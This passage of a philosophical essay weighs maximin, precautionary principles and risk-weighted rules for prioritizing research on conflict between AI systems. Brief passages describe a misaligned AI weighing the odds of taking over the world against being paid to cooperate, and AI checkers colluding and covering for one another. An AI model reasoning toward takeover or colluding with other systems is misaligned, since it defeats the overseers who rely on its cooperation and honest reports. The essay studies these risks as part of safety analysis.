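The softening programme has the same problem. If it raised the probability of conflict above 2.2%, it would be worse on average than doing nothing. If the probability followed the formula for Chicken, the smaller loss would raise it from 1% to about 4.8%, and the expected value would fall to about 76, but maximin would still rank the programme first.

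Surrogate goals, an idea of Tobias Baumann's that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among peaceful bargaining strategies, apply similar reasoning to threats. Suppose an AI system negotiates for a government that cares about its citizens, so an extortionist would threaten them. The system's designers could make it care just as much about something whose loss would hurt nobody, such as a store of worthless tokens. An extortionist who knows this can threaten the tokens and expect the same concessions. If the system refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, only the tokens are lost. The system has to give in to threats against the tokens exactly as often as it would to threats against people. If it gives in less often, the extortionist will go back to threatening people, and if more often, it will attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

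The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes policies that its researchers have begun drafting for AI companies to make highly capable systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. The researchers have also studied why AI systems might not use these improvements by default, and when promoting them could backfire. They planned to turn the drafts into concrete requests in 2026.

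Maximin supports this work only on the demanding assumption that it leaves no possibility of catastrophic conflict. The softening programme wins in the table because it turns every catastrophic conflict into a milder one, but a real agreement might fail because one side distrusts the simulator or a third party never signed it. If any such failure could still lead to −1,000, the worst outcome is unchanged and maximin again gives a tie.

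### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi illustrates the problem with maximin by imagining a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago that starts the next day, so taking it means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of taking the New York job is being stuck in a poor job, and the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe the flight and however much better the Chicago job. The same reasoning would forbid ever crossing a street or getting married.

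Harsanyi argues that under maximin, an event can determine the whole decision however unlikely it is. The foundation faces the same problem when it considers a softening programme that ruins every peaceful future. A sensible rule would give a danger less weight as it becomes less likely, until the danger no longer determined the decision.

Some of Harsanyi's other examples are about fairness. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under a rule that always puts the worst-off person first, the doctor would give the drug to the cancer patient. Rawls replied in 1974 that he had never meant the rule for small cases such as doctors and patients, since "maximin is a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi answered that a country deciding how to distribute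 medical resources faces the same question as the doctor, on a larger scale. He also asked how many people a case would have to involve before one set of moral principles replaced another.

AI conflict is certainly a large-scale matter, so Rawls's reply would not exclude it. But the reply defends maximin as a rule for a society's basic institutions, and choosing between two research programmes is a different kind of decision. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two men disagreed mainly about moral ideals. Rawls left probabilities out of his imagined choice to represent autonomy and reciprocity between citizens, while Harsanyi gave each person an equal chance of occupying every position in society to represent impersonal concern for everyone. If that is right, Rawls's argument for maximin concerns fair terms between people who have to live together, and a funder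 who is uncertain about future wars can't simply apply it.

### Rawls's conditions

Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find some possible results of the other options unacceptable. The flight to Chicago does not meet the first two conditions, because the traveller knows that crashes are very rare and cares a lot about the better job.

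The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to say when precaution against environmental threats is justified. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, report that he called the result the "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle" and considered it roughly the gist of the precautionary principle. They add that climate ethicists now use such principles with growing urgency. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has also defended a limited role for maximin in regulation. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner with examples from navigation, where people take precautions in too many ways for a single decision rule to capture.

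Catastrophic AI conflict comes closest to meeting the condition about probabilities. The simulated crises gave no stable rate of nuclear use, and none of them covered threats to cause suffering on an enormous scale. But if the foundation knows nothing about the probability of conflict, it may not know that its programme would halve that probability either. Gardiner also needs a reason to set aside far-fetched disasters, since someone can always imagine a worse one. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that everyone who works on precaution seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify it. The foundation already has to make a rough judgement about probability to say that AI conflict is realistic and an alien invasion isn't.

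Harsanyi doubts that anyone can do without probability judgements. Suppose you can choose one of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, even if you never thought of a number. Harsanyi argues that someone who follows maximin is likewise acting as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and is responsible for the consequences if it isn't. The argument is strong when both bets pay the same prize. But the foundation's two programmes offer different prizes, so its choice reveals a probability only if it is maximizing expected value, which is the rule in dispute.

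It is much harder to show that the foundation would have little to gain above the guaranteed minimum. Rawls had in mind a minimum that people would be content with, and nobody would be content with the minimums in the example, which are −1,000 for the conflict programme and −400 for the softening programme.

Even if there were a tolerable minimum, the benefits of cooperation could be far above it. Maximin looks more promising for climate policy, because cutting emissions may slow economic growth somewhat while still leaving people fairly well off. Between advanced AI systems, better cooperation might mean much faster medical progress, or settling many planets instead of a few. A defender of maximin could reply that a peaceful future is good enough and that an even richer one would add little. That view is respectable, but its defenders have to apply it consistently. Many people who care about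 the long-run future count a catastrophe as worse in proportion to the number of beings it affects. If they count the benefits of peace the same way, those benefits still matter after everyone is comfortable.

People who give suffering much more weight than happiness can consistently meet this condition, because extra happiness in a peaceful future may count for very little to them. But with those weights, expected value already puts the conflict programme first, so they don't need maximin. Harsanyi argues more generally that maximin gives reasonable advice in some of the situations Rawls describes, but only where that advice is about as good by the standard of expected utility, which is expected value with outcomes measured by how much they matter to people.

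Catastrophic conflict would be unacceptable on any view, but Rawls's condition is met only if the chosen option avoids an unacceptable outcome that the other options risk. The conflict programme reduces the risk of catastrophe but doesn't remove it, so the unacceptable outcome remains possible whatever the foundation does. In Harsanyi's example, by contrast, the traveller could be sure of avoiding a plane crash by staying in New York.

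### Minimizing the chance of disaster

Work on AI conflict mostly lowers the probability of a bad outcome, so a rule that favors such reductions without requiring exact figures would suit its defenders better than maximin. The debate about nuclear deterrence produced such a rule. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considers a superpower that believes it can prevent a nuclear attack, or nuclear blackmail leading to world domination, only by threatening to retaliate. It also believes that carrying out the threat would be wrong, since retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might end the human race. Kavka argues that it could still be right to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention would probably prevent the attack.

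The superpower has to choose between keeping its nuclear threat, which carries a smaller risk of nuclear war, and giving it up, which carries a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Maximin favours giving up the threat if doing so would rule out nuclear war, however likely domination became. Nobody has the numbers needed to calculate expected value. For such cases, Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle. When every option carries a risk of disaster, and the chooser can judge which disaster is more likely but not by how much, the chooser should pick the option least likely to lead to any disaster. He concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible.

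In the worked example, the disaster avoidance principle favours the conflict programme, which reduces the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The softening programme leaves that chance at 1% if −400 still counts as a disaster, so maximin and the disaster avoidance principle rank the two programmes in opposite orders. They disagree about deterrence for the same reason, since deterrence makes a disaster less likely but worse. Safe Pareto improvements make a disaster milder but could make it more likely.

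The principle is meant for choices between disasters of roughly similar scale, and it doesn't specify how much ordinary benefit the foundation should give up for a small reduction in risk. Its recommendation also depends on what counts as a disaster. Suppose the foundation counts a permanently impoverished future as a disaster, puts its probability at 20%, and expects the gains programme to reduce that to 18%. The principle then favours the gains programme, which cuts the probability of disaster by two percentage points, over the conflict programme, which cuts it by half a percentage point. Someone who fears astronomical suffering will say that the two disasters aren't comparable, but that is harder to argue for someone who expects AI conflict to end civilization without vast suffering afterwards.

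Jefferson McMahan reached the opposite conclusion about deterrence with a related rule. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), he argues that a policy is better if it lowers the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the probability of a much less bad one, provided that the rise is not significantly greater than the fall and the policy has no other bad effects large enough to outweigh the benefit. McMahan thought that nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination, partly because it might prevent future generations from existing. He therefore concluded that an American policy of disarmament and non-nuclear defence would be better than deterrence.

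The two rules can support different policies given the same probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that deterrence has a 2% chance of nuclear war and a 1% chance of domination, while disarmament has a 0.5% chance of war and a 3% chance of domination. The total chance of disaster is 3% with deterrence and 3.5% with disarmament, so the disaster avoidance principle supports deterrence. McMahan's rule supports disarmament, because it makes war 1.5 points less likely and domination only 2 points more likely.

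McMahan points out that his argument would be weaker if nuclear war were very unlikely under deterrence, because there would be little probability left to remove. Likewise, if the probability of AI conflict is 1%, even a perfect programme can lower it by only one percentage point. Under his rule, other losses can also outweigh the reduction in risk, and a foundation that funds the conflict programme gives up 10 units of benefit whenever peace holds. To apply the rule, the foundation would have to weigh that loss against the reduction in risk, much as it would if it were maximizing expected value.

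## Does the precautionary principle single out conflict?

Governments use the precautionary principle for dangers that nobody can prove or measure. It grew out of environmental policy in the 1980s, partly in response to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease and acted too late to prevent severe harm. AI conflict looks like a natural case for the principle, since the harm could be enormous and nobody knows the probability.

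Versions of the precautionary principle differ widely in what they demand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two famous wordings. Under the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and placing the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on the activity.

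A third kind of principle applies only to catastrophes. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the philosopher Daniel Steel analyses every version of the precautionary principle as a combination of a harm, a level of knowledge about that harm, and a recommended precaution. The three kinds compare as follows.

| Version | Harm | Knowledge | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
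| Strong (Wingspread) | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and make the activity's supporters bear the burden of proof |
| Catastrophic | Catastrophe | Probability possibly unknown | Take precautions against the worst case |

The weak version is useful against a funder who refuses to support any work on AI conflict until someone proves that the danger is real, but not against one who takes the danger seriously and still expects the gains programme to do more good. Cass Sunstein considers weak versions trivial because everyone already accepts that action can't wait for absolute proof. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that regulators have often treated the lack of conclusive proof as a reason not to act. It also describes Steel's reply to Sunstein, that the weak version excludes any decision rule that leads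 to inaction whenever the evidence is uncertain. A foundation would break this requirement if it funded nothing until it had a numerical probability of conflict, but not if it spent the money on the gains programme.

The strong version demands more, but it applies to different people. It requires a government to restrict activities that might cause harm, such as handing escalation decisions to AI systems. A foundation choosing between two research programmes is not carrying out a dangerous activity, whichever one it chooses.

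One moral argument for precaution puts preventing harm above creating benefits. On this view, a government's duty not to harm its population overrides its weaker duty to do good, so a decision that leads to harm is worse than one that forgoes a benefit. This matters a great deal to a government about to deploy AI weapons, but less to a foundation, which would not be the cause of a war it failed to prevent.

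### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

Although Sunstein is the best-known critic of strong precautionary principles, he proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). He gives it three foundations. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of precaution come now and the benefits come in the distant future. The third foundation is the distinction between risk and uncertainty.

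The first two foundations correct mistakes in applying expected value, and only the third goes beyond it. A funder that had valued catastrophic conflict as a loss of 100, and then realized that 1,000 was closer, would have a good reason to reconsider its choice. But the worked example already counts the full loss, and the gains programme still has the higher expected value. The warning about delay gives no reason to prefer one programme over the other either, because both cost money now and bring benefits later.

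Sunstein has since examined that third foundation more closely, with AI as one of his examples. He asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and he thinks nobody has a basis for an answer. He calls uncertainty *bounded* when the probability is known to lie within a certain range, and *pure* when nobody can say anything about the probability.

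Decisions are sometimes easy when uncertainty is bounded. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should go ahead without a more precise estimate. Similarly, if the foundation knew that the probability of conflict lay between 2% and 10%, it could choose the conflict programme without settling on a figure, because the whole range is above the break-even point of about 1.8%. A range from 0.02% to 10% would not settle the choice, because it extends below that point.

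Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin under pure uncertainty and answers two objections. Some economists hold that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes probabilities, which the chooser lacks. Others deny that pure uncertainty exists, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they believe in, much as Harsanyi argued with his election bets. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, even though the dogs don't know how likely the dangers they face really are.

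Sunstein takes what maximin gives up more seriously. Everyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe, and they need no special principle to justify it. But removing the worst cases that AI might cause would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the chooser loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin picks the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large.

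These questions give the foundation more guidance than maximin alone. The softening programme, which makes conflict less harmful, improves the worst outcome by 600 and gives up only 10 if peace holds, so it does very well on those numbers. The conflict programme does not, because its worst outcome is still −1,000. Sunstein adds that if two options have roughly equal downsides, we should choose the one with a far better upside. The conflict and gains programmes have the same worst outcome, so this would favour the gains programme if the benefits of cooperation were large enough.

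Maximin also becomes unworkable when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards, all with unknown probabilities, along with other extremely bad hazards that have up to a 90% chance of happening. Paying to remove even one of the possible catastrophes might leave nothing to spend on the near-certain harms. Someone who funds work on AI faces a similar list, including engineered pandemics, AI systems that turn against people, and conflict between AI systems. A principle that applies to every possible catastrophe doesn't determine which to deal with first. Researchers who fear astronomical suffering can answer that the worst conflicts would be far worse than anything else on the list, but then conflict comes first because of the size of the harm.

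Sunstein doesn't think any simple rule settles the hardest cases. He concludes that when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent, strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some later prove unnecessary.

### The bar for taking a danger seriously

In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) uses maximin to argue for regulating AI. He was responding to an argument in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that governments should not act on estimates of extinction risk that nobody can properly calculate. Tokson answers that governments already regulate genetic modification, pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities. When a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he argues, maximin justifies regulating to reduce that risk without waiting for better numbers. He gave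 the example of SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, which the governor later vetoed.

Tokson also defends the estimates. He says most AI experts in one survey put the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. He thinks people can form such estimates by breaking the scenario into parts, such as whether AI will become far more capable than people and whether its goals will then conflict with theirs, and multiplying the probabilities of the parts. Each part has precedents. For instance, people have had trouble getting both AI systems and corporations to pursue the intended goals, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. For nuclear use by language models, the same method gave estimates from 0.4% to 19%, depending on which simulation supplied one of the probabilities.

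The argument supports regulating AI more strongly than it supports prioritizing conflict. The survey is about extinction, which could happen without AI systems fighting each other. If extinction has a value of 0 on the worked example's scale, halving a 10% chance of it adds 5 to expected value, while the gains programme adds 9. Maximin can't reverse this order, since it would again produce a tie. Tokson allows that regulation might be unjustified if its uncertain costs outweighed its uncertain benefits, which leaves room for the comparison that the foundation has to make.

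In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) offers a simpler rule: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticizing a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. He argues that dismissing a danger to the whole species takes a much stronger case than investigating it. Many institutions set their standards of proof by how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

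Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned about the seals six months earlier and opposed the launch the day before. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten humanity, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The 1% risk in the worked example is 100,000 times that limit, and the conflict programme would reduce it only to 50,000 times the limit.

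Price's rule is consistent with expected value here, since the break-even probability for the conflict programme also falls as the loss grows. Under the rule, it is unreasonable to ignore catastrophic conflict even if its probability is well below 1%. But many other dangers also meet such a low threshold, and the rule doesn't rank them. Price wanted one inclusive community to deal with both the short-term and long-term risks of AI.

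### The paralysis objection

If every serious danger is a reason for precaution, there will often be reasons for precaution on both sides of a choice. Pesticides, for example, harm farm workers and wildlife but also prevent malaria and crop failure. Sunstein (2003) argues more generally that the precautionary principle, taken at its full strength, "leads in no direction at all."

Suppose the principle forbids anything that carries a plausible risk of catastrophe. AI systems that negotiate for states might start a war, so the principle forbids deploying them. A government could respond by restricting such systems, or by requiring developers to train them to avoid conflict. But these precautions could also have catastrophic consequences.

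One risk of restricting cooperation between AI systems is that diseases go uncured. AI systems that can share data and divide work across companies and countries might find treatments years earlier than systems that can't. If a disease killed a million people a year and restrictions delayed its cure by ten years, ten million people would die waiting. That is far less bad than the loss of civilization, but the same delay could also leave the world without a defence against a much worse pandemic.

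Another possible catastrophe is that a single AI power comes to dominate everyone else. Conflict needs at least two sides, so one government, company or AI system could prevent it by becoming too strong for anyone to resist. The resulting peace could be a permanent tyranny. The debate between Kavka and McMahan about nuclear deterrence was about a similar choice between risking war and risking domination by a rival.

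Precautions against conflict could also make it easier for AI systems to collude against people. Companies may use one AI system to check the work of another, which only helps if the checker reports what it finds. Systems that have learned to trust each other's promises and avoid confrontation might cover for each other. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate risk from conflict.

A principle that forbids every plausible risk of catastrophe also forbids precautions against conflict, because they carry such risks themselves. It forbids doing nothing, which leaves the original danger in place, and it forbids compromises such as restricting only some systems, which keep part of both dangers. Since the principle rules out every option, it can't recommend the conflict programme or anything else.

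### Plausibility and proportionality

Defenders of precaution reply that the objection applies to a principle that hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. But most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and historical studies suggest that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are usually unequal.

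Many versions also set a threshold of plausibility. Any food might have an undiscovered harmful effect, but since this is equally true of every food, it is no reason to avoid a particular one. The European Commission's 2000 guidance calls for a scientific evaluation, reasonable grounds for concern, and an examination of the costs and benefits of acting or not acting. The fear that nanoparticles harm the lungs as asbestos does might meet such a threshold, while the fear that tiny self-replicating robots will consume the world might not.

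The threshold excludes fanciful dangers, but it doesn't exclude the dangers of preventing conflict. People have suffered under tyrannies and cartels, so domination by one AI power and collusion between AI systems are no more fanciful than war between AI systems. The threshold may even exclude the conflicts that some researchers fear most. The simulated crises provide some evidence about wars but none about threats to cause astronomical suffering, so a principle that requires scientific evidence would apply more easily to the milder kind of conflict, where prevention has the most difficulty outweighing the gains from cooperation.

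A looser threshold might admit both. The philosopher David Resnik's version of the principle calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and he counts analogy, precedent and coherence as grounds for plausibility. Extortion between people is a precedent for extortion between AI systems. Resnik also holds that a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain not to happen, so knowing that a threat passes his test would not help a foundation much in deciding how much to spend.

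In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel answers the paralysis objection by requiring proportionality. Critics argue that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. In response, Steel allows different versions for different contexts, provided that each is consistent and efficient. A consistent version does not recommend against the very precaution it recommends. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

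Suppose a version of the principle calls for restrictions wherever there is a plausible route to catastrophe, and someone proposes a ban on all negotiation between AI systems. If the ban could plausibly leave the world unable to stop a pandemic, the principle also recommends against the ban, so it fails the consistency requirement. One remedy is to require stronger evidence of harm, if the risk of AI warfare would meet that standard and the pandemic risk would not. Another is a narrower precaution, such as requiring a person to approve any military escalation that an AI system proposes. This has a much weaker link to pandemics than the ban does, and fewer downsides.

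Proportionality thus lets a precautionary principle recommend something, and it favours narrow measures. But it doesn't rank the foundation's two programmes, since a consistent version of the principle could approve research on conflict without putting it ahead of the gains programme. Someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering could instead give up the principle. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* (2005) criticises popular versions of the principle and argues that it works better to treat gains and losses symmetrically and compare their expected values. It adds that expected value still justifies great caution about new technologies that could transform the world.

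### Testing for an opposite disaster

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed two tests for arguments about nanotechnology that start from the mere possibility of a good or bad result. Such arguments can be sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and points it at his head for fun, the mere possibility that it is loaded is enough reason for him to stop. But people can invent such arguments for or against almost anything, and they tend to notice the ones that support what they already believe.

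Hansson's first test, the test of alternative effects, is to check whether the same action could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. If it could, the original argument fails. One argument against nanotechnology was that armies might attack each other with insect-sized flying robots. Hansson points out that armies might also use them to gather intelligence, and that reliable intelligence on both sides could make war less likely. The critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and the defender could answer that better intelligence would leave terrorists fewer places to hide. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute, but applying the test requires each side to state its assumptions.

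As a precaution against AI conflict, a company could train its agents by rewarding them for making concessions and reaching agreements in simulated disputes. This might prevent a catastrophic war, and Payne's games, in which no model ever chose a concession, suggest a need for it. But agents that concede too much could cause the opposite disaster. An agent that always backs down is like a driver in Chicken who always swerves. If every agent had this training, nobody would crash. If only some developers used it, the others could go straight every time, and a ruthless government or company might take control of the world without a fight.

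This scenario requires the agents to concede even on vital matters, rivals to find out and exploit it, and people to let it continue. A catastrophic war between untrained agents also depends on a chain of uncertain steps, and nobody can say with confidence which chain is more plausible. Hansson's test treats two possibilities as equally plausible when we can't tell which is more plausible, so the result depends on whether avoiding domination is at least as urgent as avoiding war. If the two are equally urgent, the argument for the training fails, although this doesn't show that the training would be wrong. If domination is the worse disaster, the test counts against the training. Someone who thinks a carried-out threat could cause far more suffering than any tyranny can still defend the training.

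The company could also change the training to teach agents to check whether an apparent attack is real before retaliating, and to look for settlements that every side prefers to fighting, while still refusing extortion and reporting misconduct by other AI systems. These agents would be harder to exploit, and their training would not reward them for covering for each other. For agents that negotiate business contracts, it is hard to think of an equally plausible disaster that this training could cause. It is easier for military agents, because an enemy that expects a delay before retaliation may be tempted to strike first. The safest form of the training is therefore weakest in military settings, where a catastrophic war seems most likely to start.

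Hansson's second test, the test of alternative causes, is whether the result is just as possible without the action. Critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but Hansson answers that almost any useful new technology might do that. This test weakens some objections to preventing conflict. AI systems might collude, or one AI power might dominate the world, even if nobody tried to prevent conflict. Those dangers count against a precaution only to the extent that the precaution makes them more likely.

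The same test weakens the argument for putting conflict first. Supporters of nanotechnology said it might provide cheap ways to remove salt from seawater. Hansson replies that nobody knew which technology would achieve this, so the hope supported scientific research in general. Likewise, funding research on AI conflict might prevent a global catastrophe, but so might funding research on alignment or pandemics, and the gains programme might help too. To favour research on conflict, a foundation needs a reason to think it would prevent more harm than the others.

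## What do rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes recommend?

A foundation that trusts its rough probabilities may still be risk-averse, a term economists use for two attitudes. One concerns how much good each extra unit of something does. The other concerns how heavily worse outcomes should count in a decision, and only this one changes the decision rule.

### When each extra unit is worth less

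Many people would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100, although the gamble pays $50 on average. One explanation is that the first $40 does them more good than the next $60 would. Such people can still maximize expected value, if value means the good the money does them and not the number of dollars.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training AI systems to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. It recommends aiming for the utility function *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*), where *w* is the AI's wealth and *α* controls how quickly extra dollars lose value. With *α* at 0.01, the certain $40 scores 0.33 and the even chance of $100 scores 0.32. No amount of wealth can score more than 1, so vast wealth is worth little more than a few hundred dollars.

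The aim is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI whose goals turn out wrong. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world, and a 51% chance of being paid as promised if it cooperates. If it valued every dollar equally, it would cooperate only for about 98% of everything it could seize. If it were risk-averse, with *α* at 0.01, it would cooperate for $394. An AI that was almost certain of winning would still rebel. Forethought reports early experiments in which risk aversion learned on small gambles carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large ones.

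This proposal concerns the attitudes of AI systems, not those of whoever sets priorities, but it could affect how likely the systems are to fight. In the dispute over a territory worth 100, no division could satisfy two countries that each expected a 70% chance of winning, because each valued war at 60. If the curve above described how both valued units of territory instead of dollars, each would value the same war at about 48. A 50-50 split would then satisfy both, although at least one would still be overestimating its chances.

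Diminishing value affects the numbers the foundation enters in its table. The gains programme might double the resources of a peaceful future but raise its value only from 100 to 110, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Someone who thinks the extra resources would matter even less should replace the 110 with a lower number, which may rank the conflict programme first without a new decision rule.

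Diminishing value can't explain all the caution people show, however. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* draws this lesson from a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would always turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If diminishing value were the only reason, each extra dollar would have to lose value so fast that they would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Few people are that timid, so something else must explain why they refuse the small bet.

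### Weighting the worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarizes a theory in which that something else is a person's attitude to risk, separate from both their probabilities and the value they place on outcomes. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. Put an option's outcomes in order from worst to best, with values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Then

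REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃ + … + *p*ₙ)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

The function *r* turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight. It never decreases, and it runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives expected value. If *r* is convex, curving upwards like *p*², uncertain improvements get a weight smaller than their probability, and the person is risk-avoidant.

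In Buchak's example, someone chooses between a start-up and a stable job with a value of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of ending at 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, slightly better than the stable job. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.01 become 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, and the start-up scores 3.10, below the stable job.

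Each of the foundation's programmes has two outcomes. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the conflict programme scores −1,000 + 0.995² × 1,100 = 89.0 and the gains programme scores −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,110 = 87.9, so the conflict programme now comes first. If *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, the conflict programme comes first when *k* is above about 1.8.

In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) describes the same rule as giving each outcome a weight that depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. Under *p*², a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The risk-avoidant foundation thus acts as if disaster were about twice as likely as it believes.

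This may suit people who feel that eliminating a small risk of catastrophe is special. Stefánsson notes in *Catastrophic Risk* that expected utility values cutting that risk from 51% to 50% exactly as much as cutting it from 1% to 0%, and he asks whether that is right for catastrophes. Under *p*², the second cut is worth twice as much as the first. But *p*² gives hardly any bonus for reaching zero itself, since halving a 1% risk is worth almost exactly half as much as eliminating it. A conflict programme that only partly succeeds therefore gets nearly proportional credit, which it did not get under maximin.

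### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk is the average outcome within a chosen worst share of cases. Bank regulators call it expected shortfall and use it to decide how much capital banks need to cover trading losses. For the conflict programme, the worst 5% of cases are the 0.5% with conflict and another 4.5% with peace. The average is (0.5 × −1,000 + 4.5 × 100) / 5 = −10. For the gains programme, the average is (1 × −1,000 + 4 × 110) / 5 = −112.

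The ranking depends on the share of worst cases averaged. Over the worst 0.5% or fewer, both programmes average −1,000, so they tie, as they do under maximin. The conflict programme leads at every share between 0.5% and 56%. Over all cases, the measure equals expected value, and the gains programme leads.

| Option | Expected value | Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
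| No action | 89 | 78.1 | −120 |
| Conflict programme | 94.5 | 89.0 | −10 |
| Gains programme | 98.9 | 87.9 | −112 |
| Softening programme | 95 | 90.1 | 0 |

The softening programme comes first under both risk-averse measures, but it would fall behind the conflict programme on all three measures if making conflict milder also raised the probability of conflict from 1% to just over 1.1%.

Conditional value at risk is a special case of Buchak's formula. For the worst 5%, *r* stays at 0 until *p* reaches 0.95 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Both rules start to favour the conflict programme when they weight a 1% chance of disaster as if it were about 1.8%, the probability at which expected value also starts to favour it. This happens at an exponent of 1.8 for Buchak's rule and a share of 56% for conditional value at risk. In this example, being risk-averse has the same effect as being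 more pessimistic about conflict.

### The dismal theorem

At moderate settings, neither rule lets an unlikely disaster determine the whole decision. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that such a disaster can determine the decision even under ordinary expected utility, which gives bad outcomes no extra weight, if the distribution of losses has a fat tail.

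A distribution has a fat tail, in his sense, when the probability of an event falls more slowly than exponentially as the event becomes more extreme. Conte and Kelly (2021) put the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean at 0.13% for a normal distribution, or bell curve. The chance of landing more than ten standard deviations above it is less than one in a billion trillion. For Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed distribution, the chances are 0.7% and about 1 in 4,800.

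Weitzman assumes that extra consumption matters more to people the less they have. With a standard degree of risk aversion, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is now if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. In his model, the amount people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future is the average worth of that unit across all possible futures, discounted for time.

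If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite, because the probability of a collapse falls faster than the value of the extra unit rises. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. This means averaging over many bell curves, some of them very wide, which gives Student's *t* curve with a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains fat with any finite amount of data.

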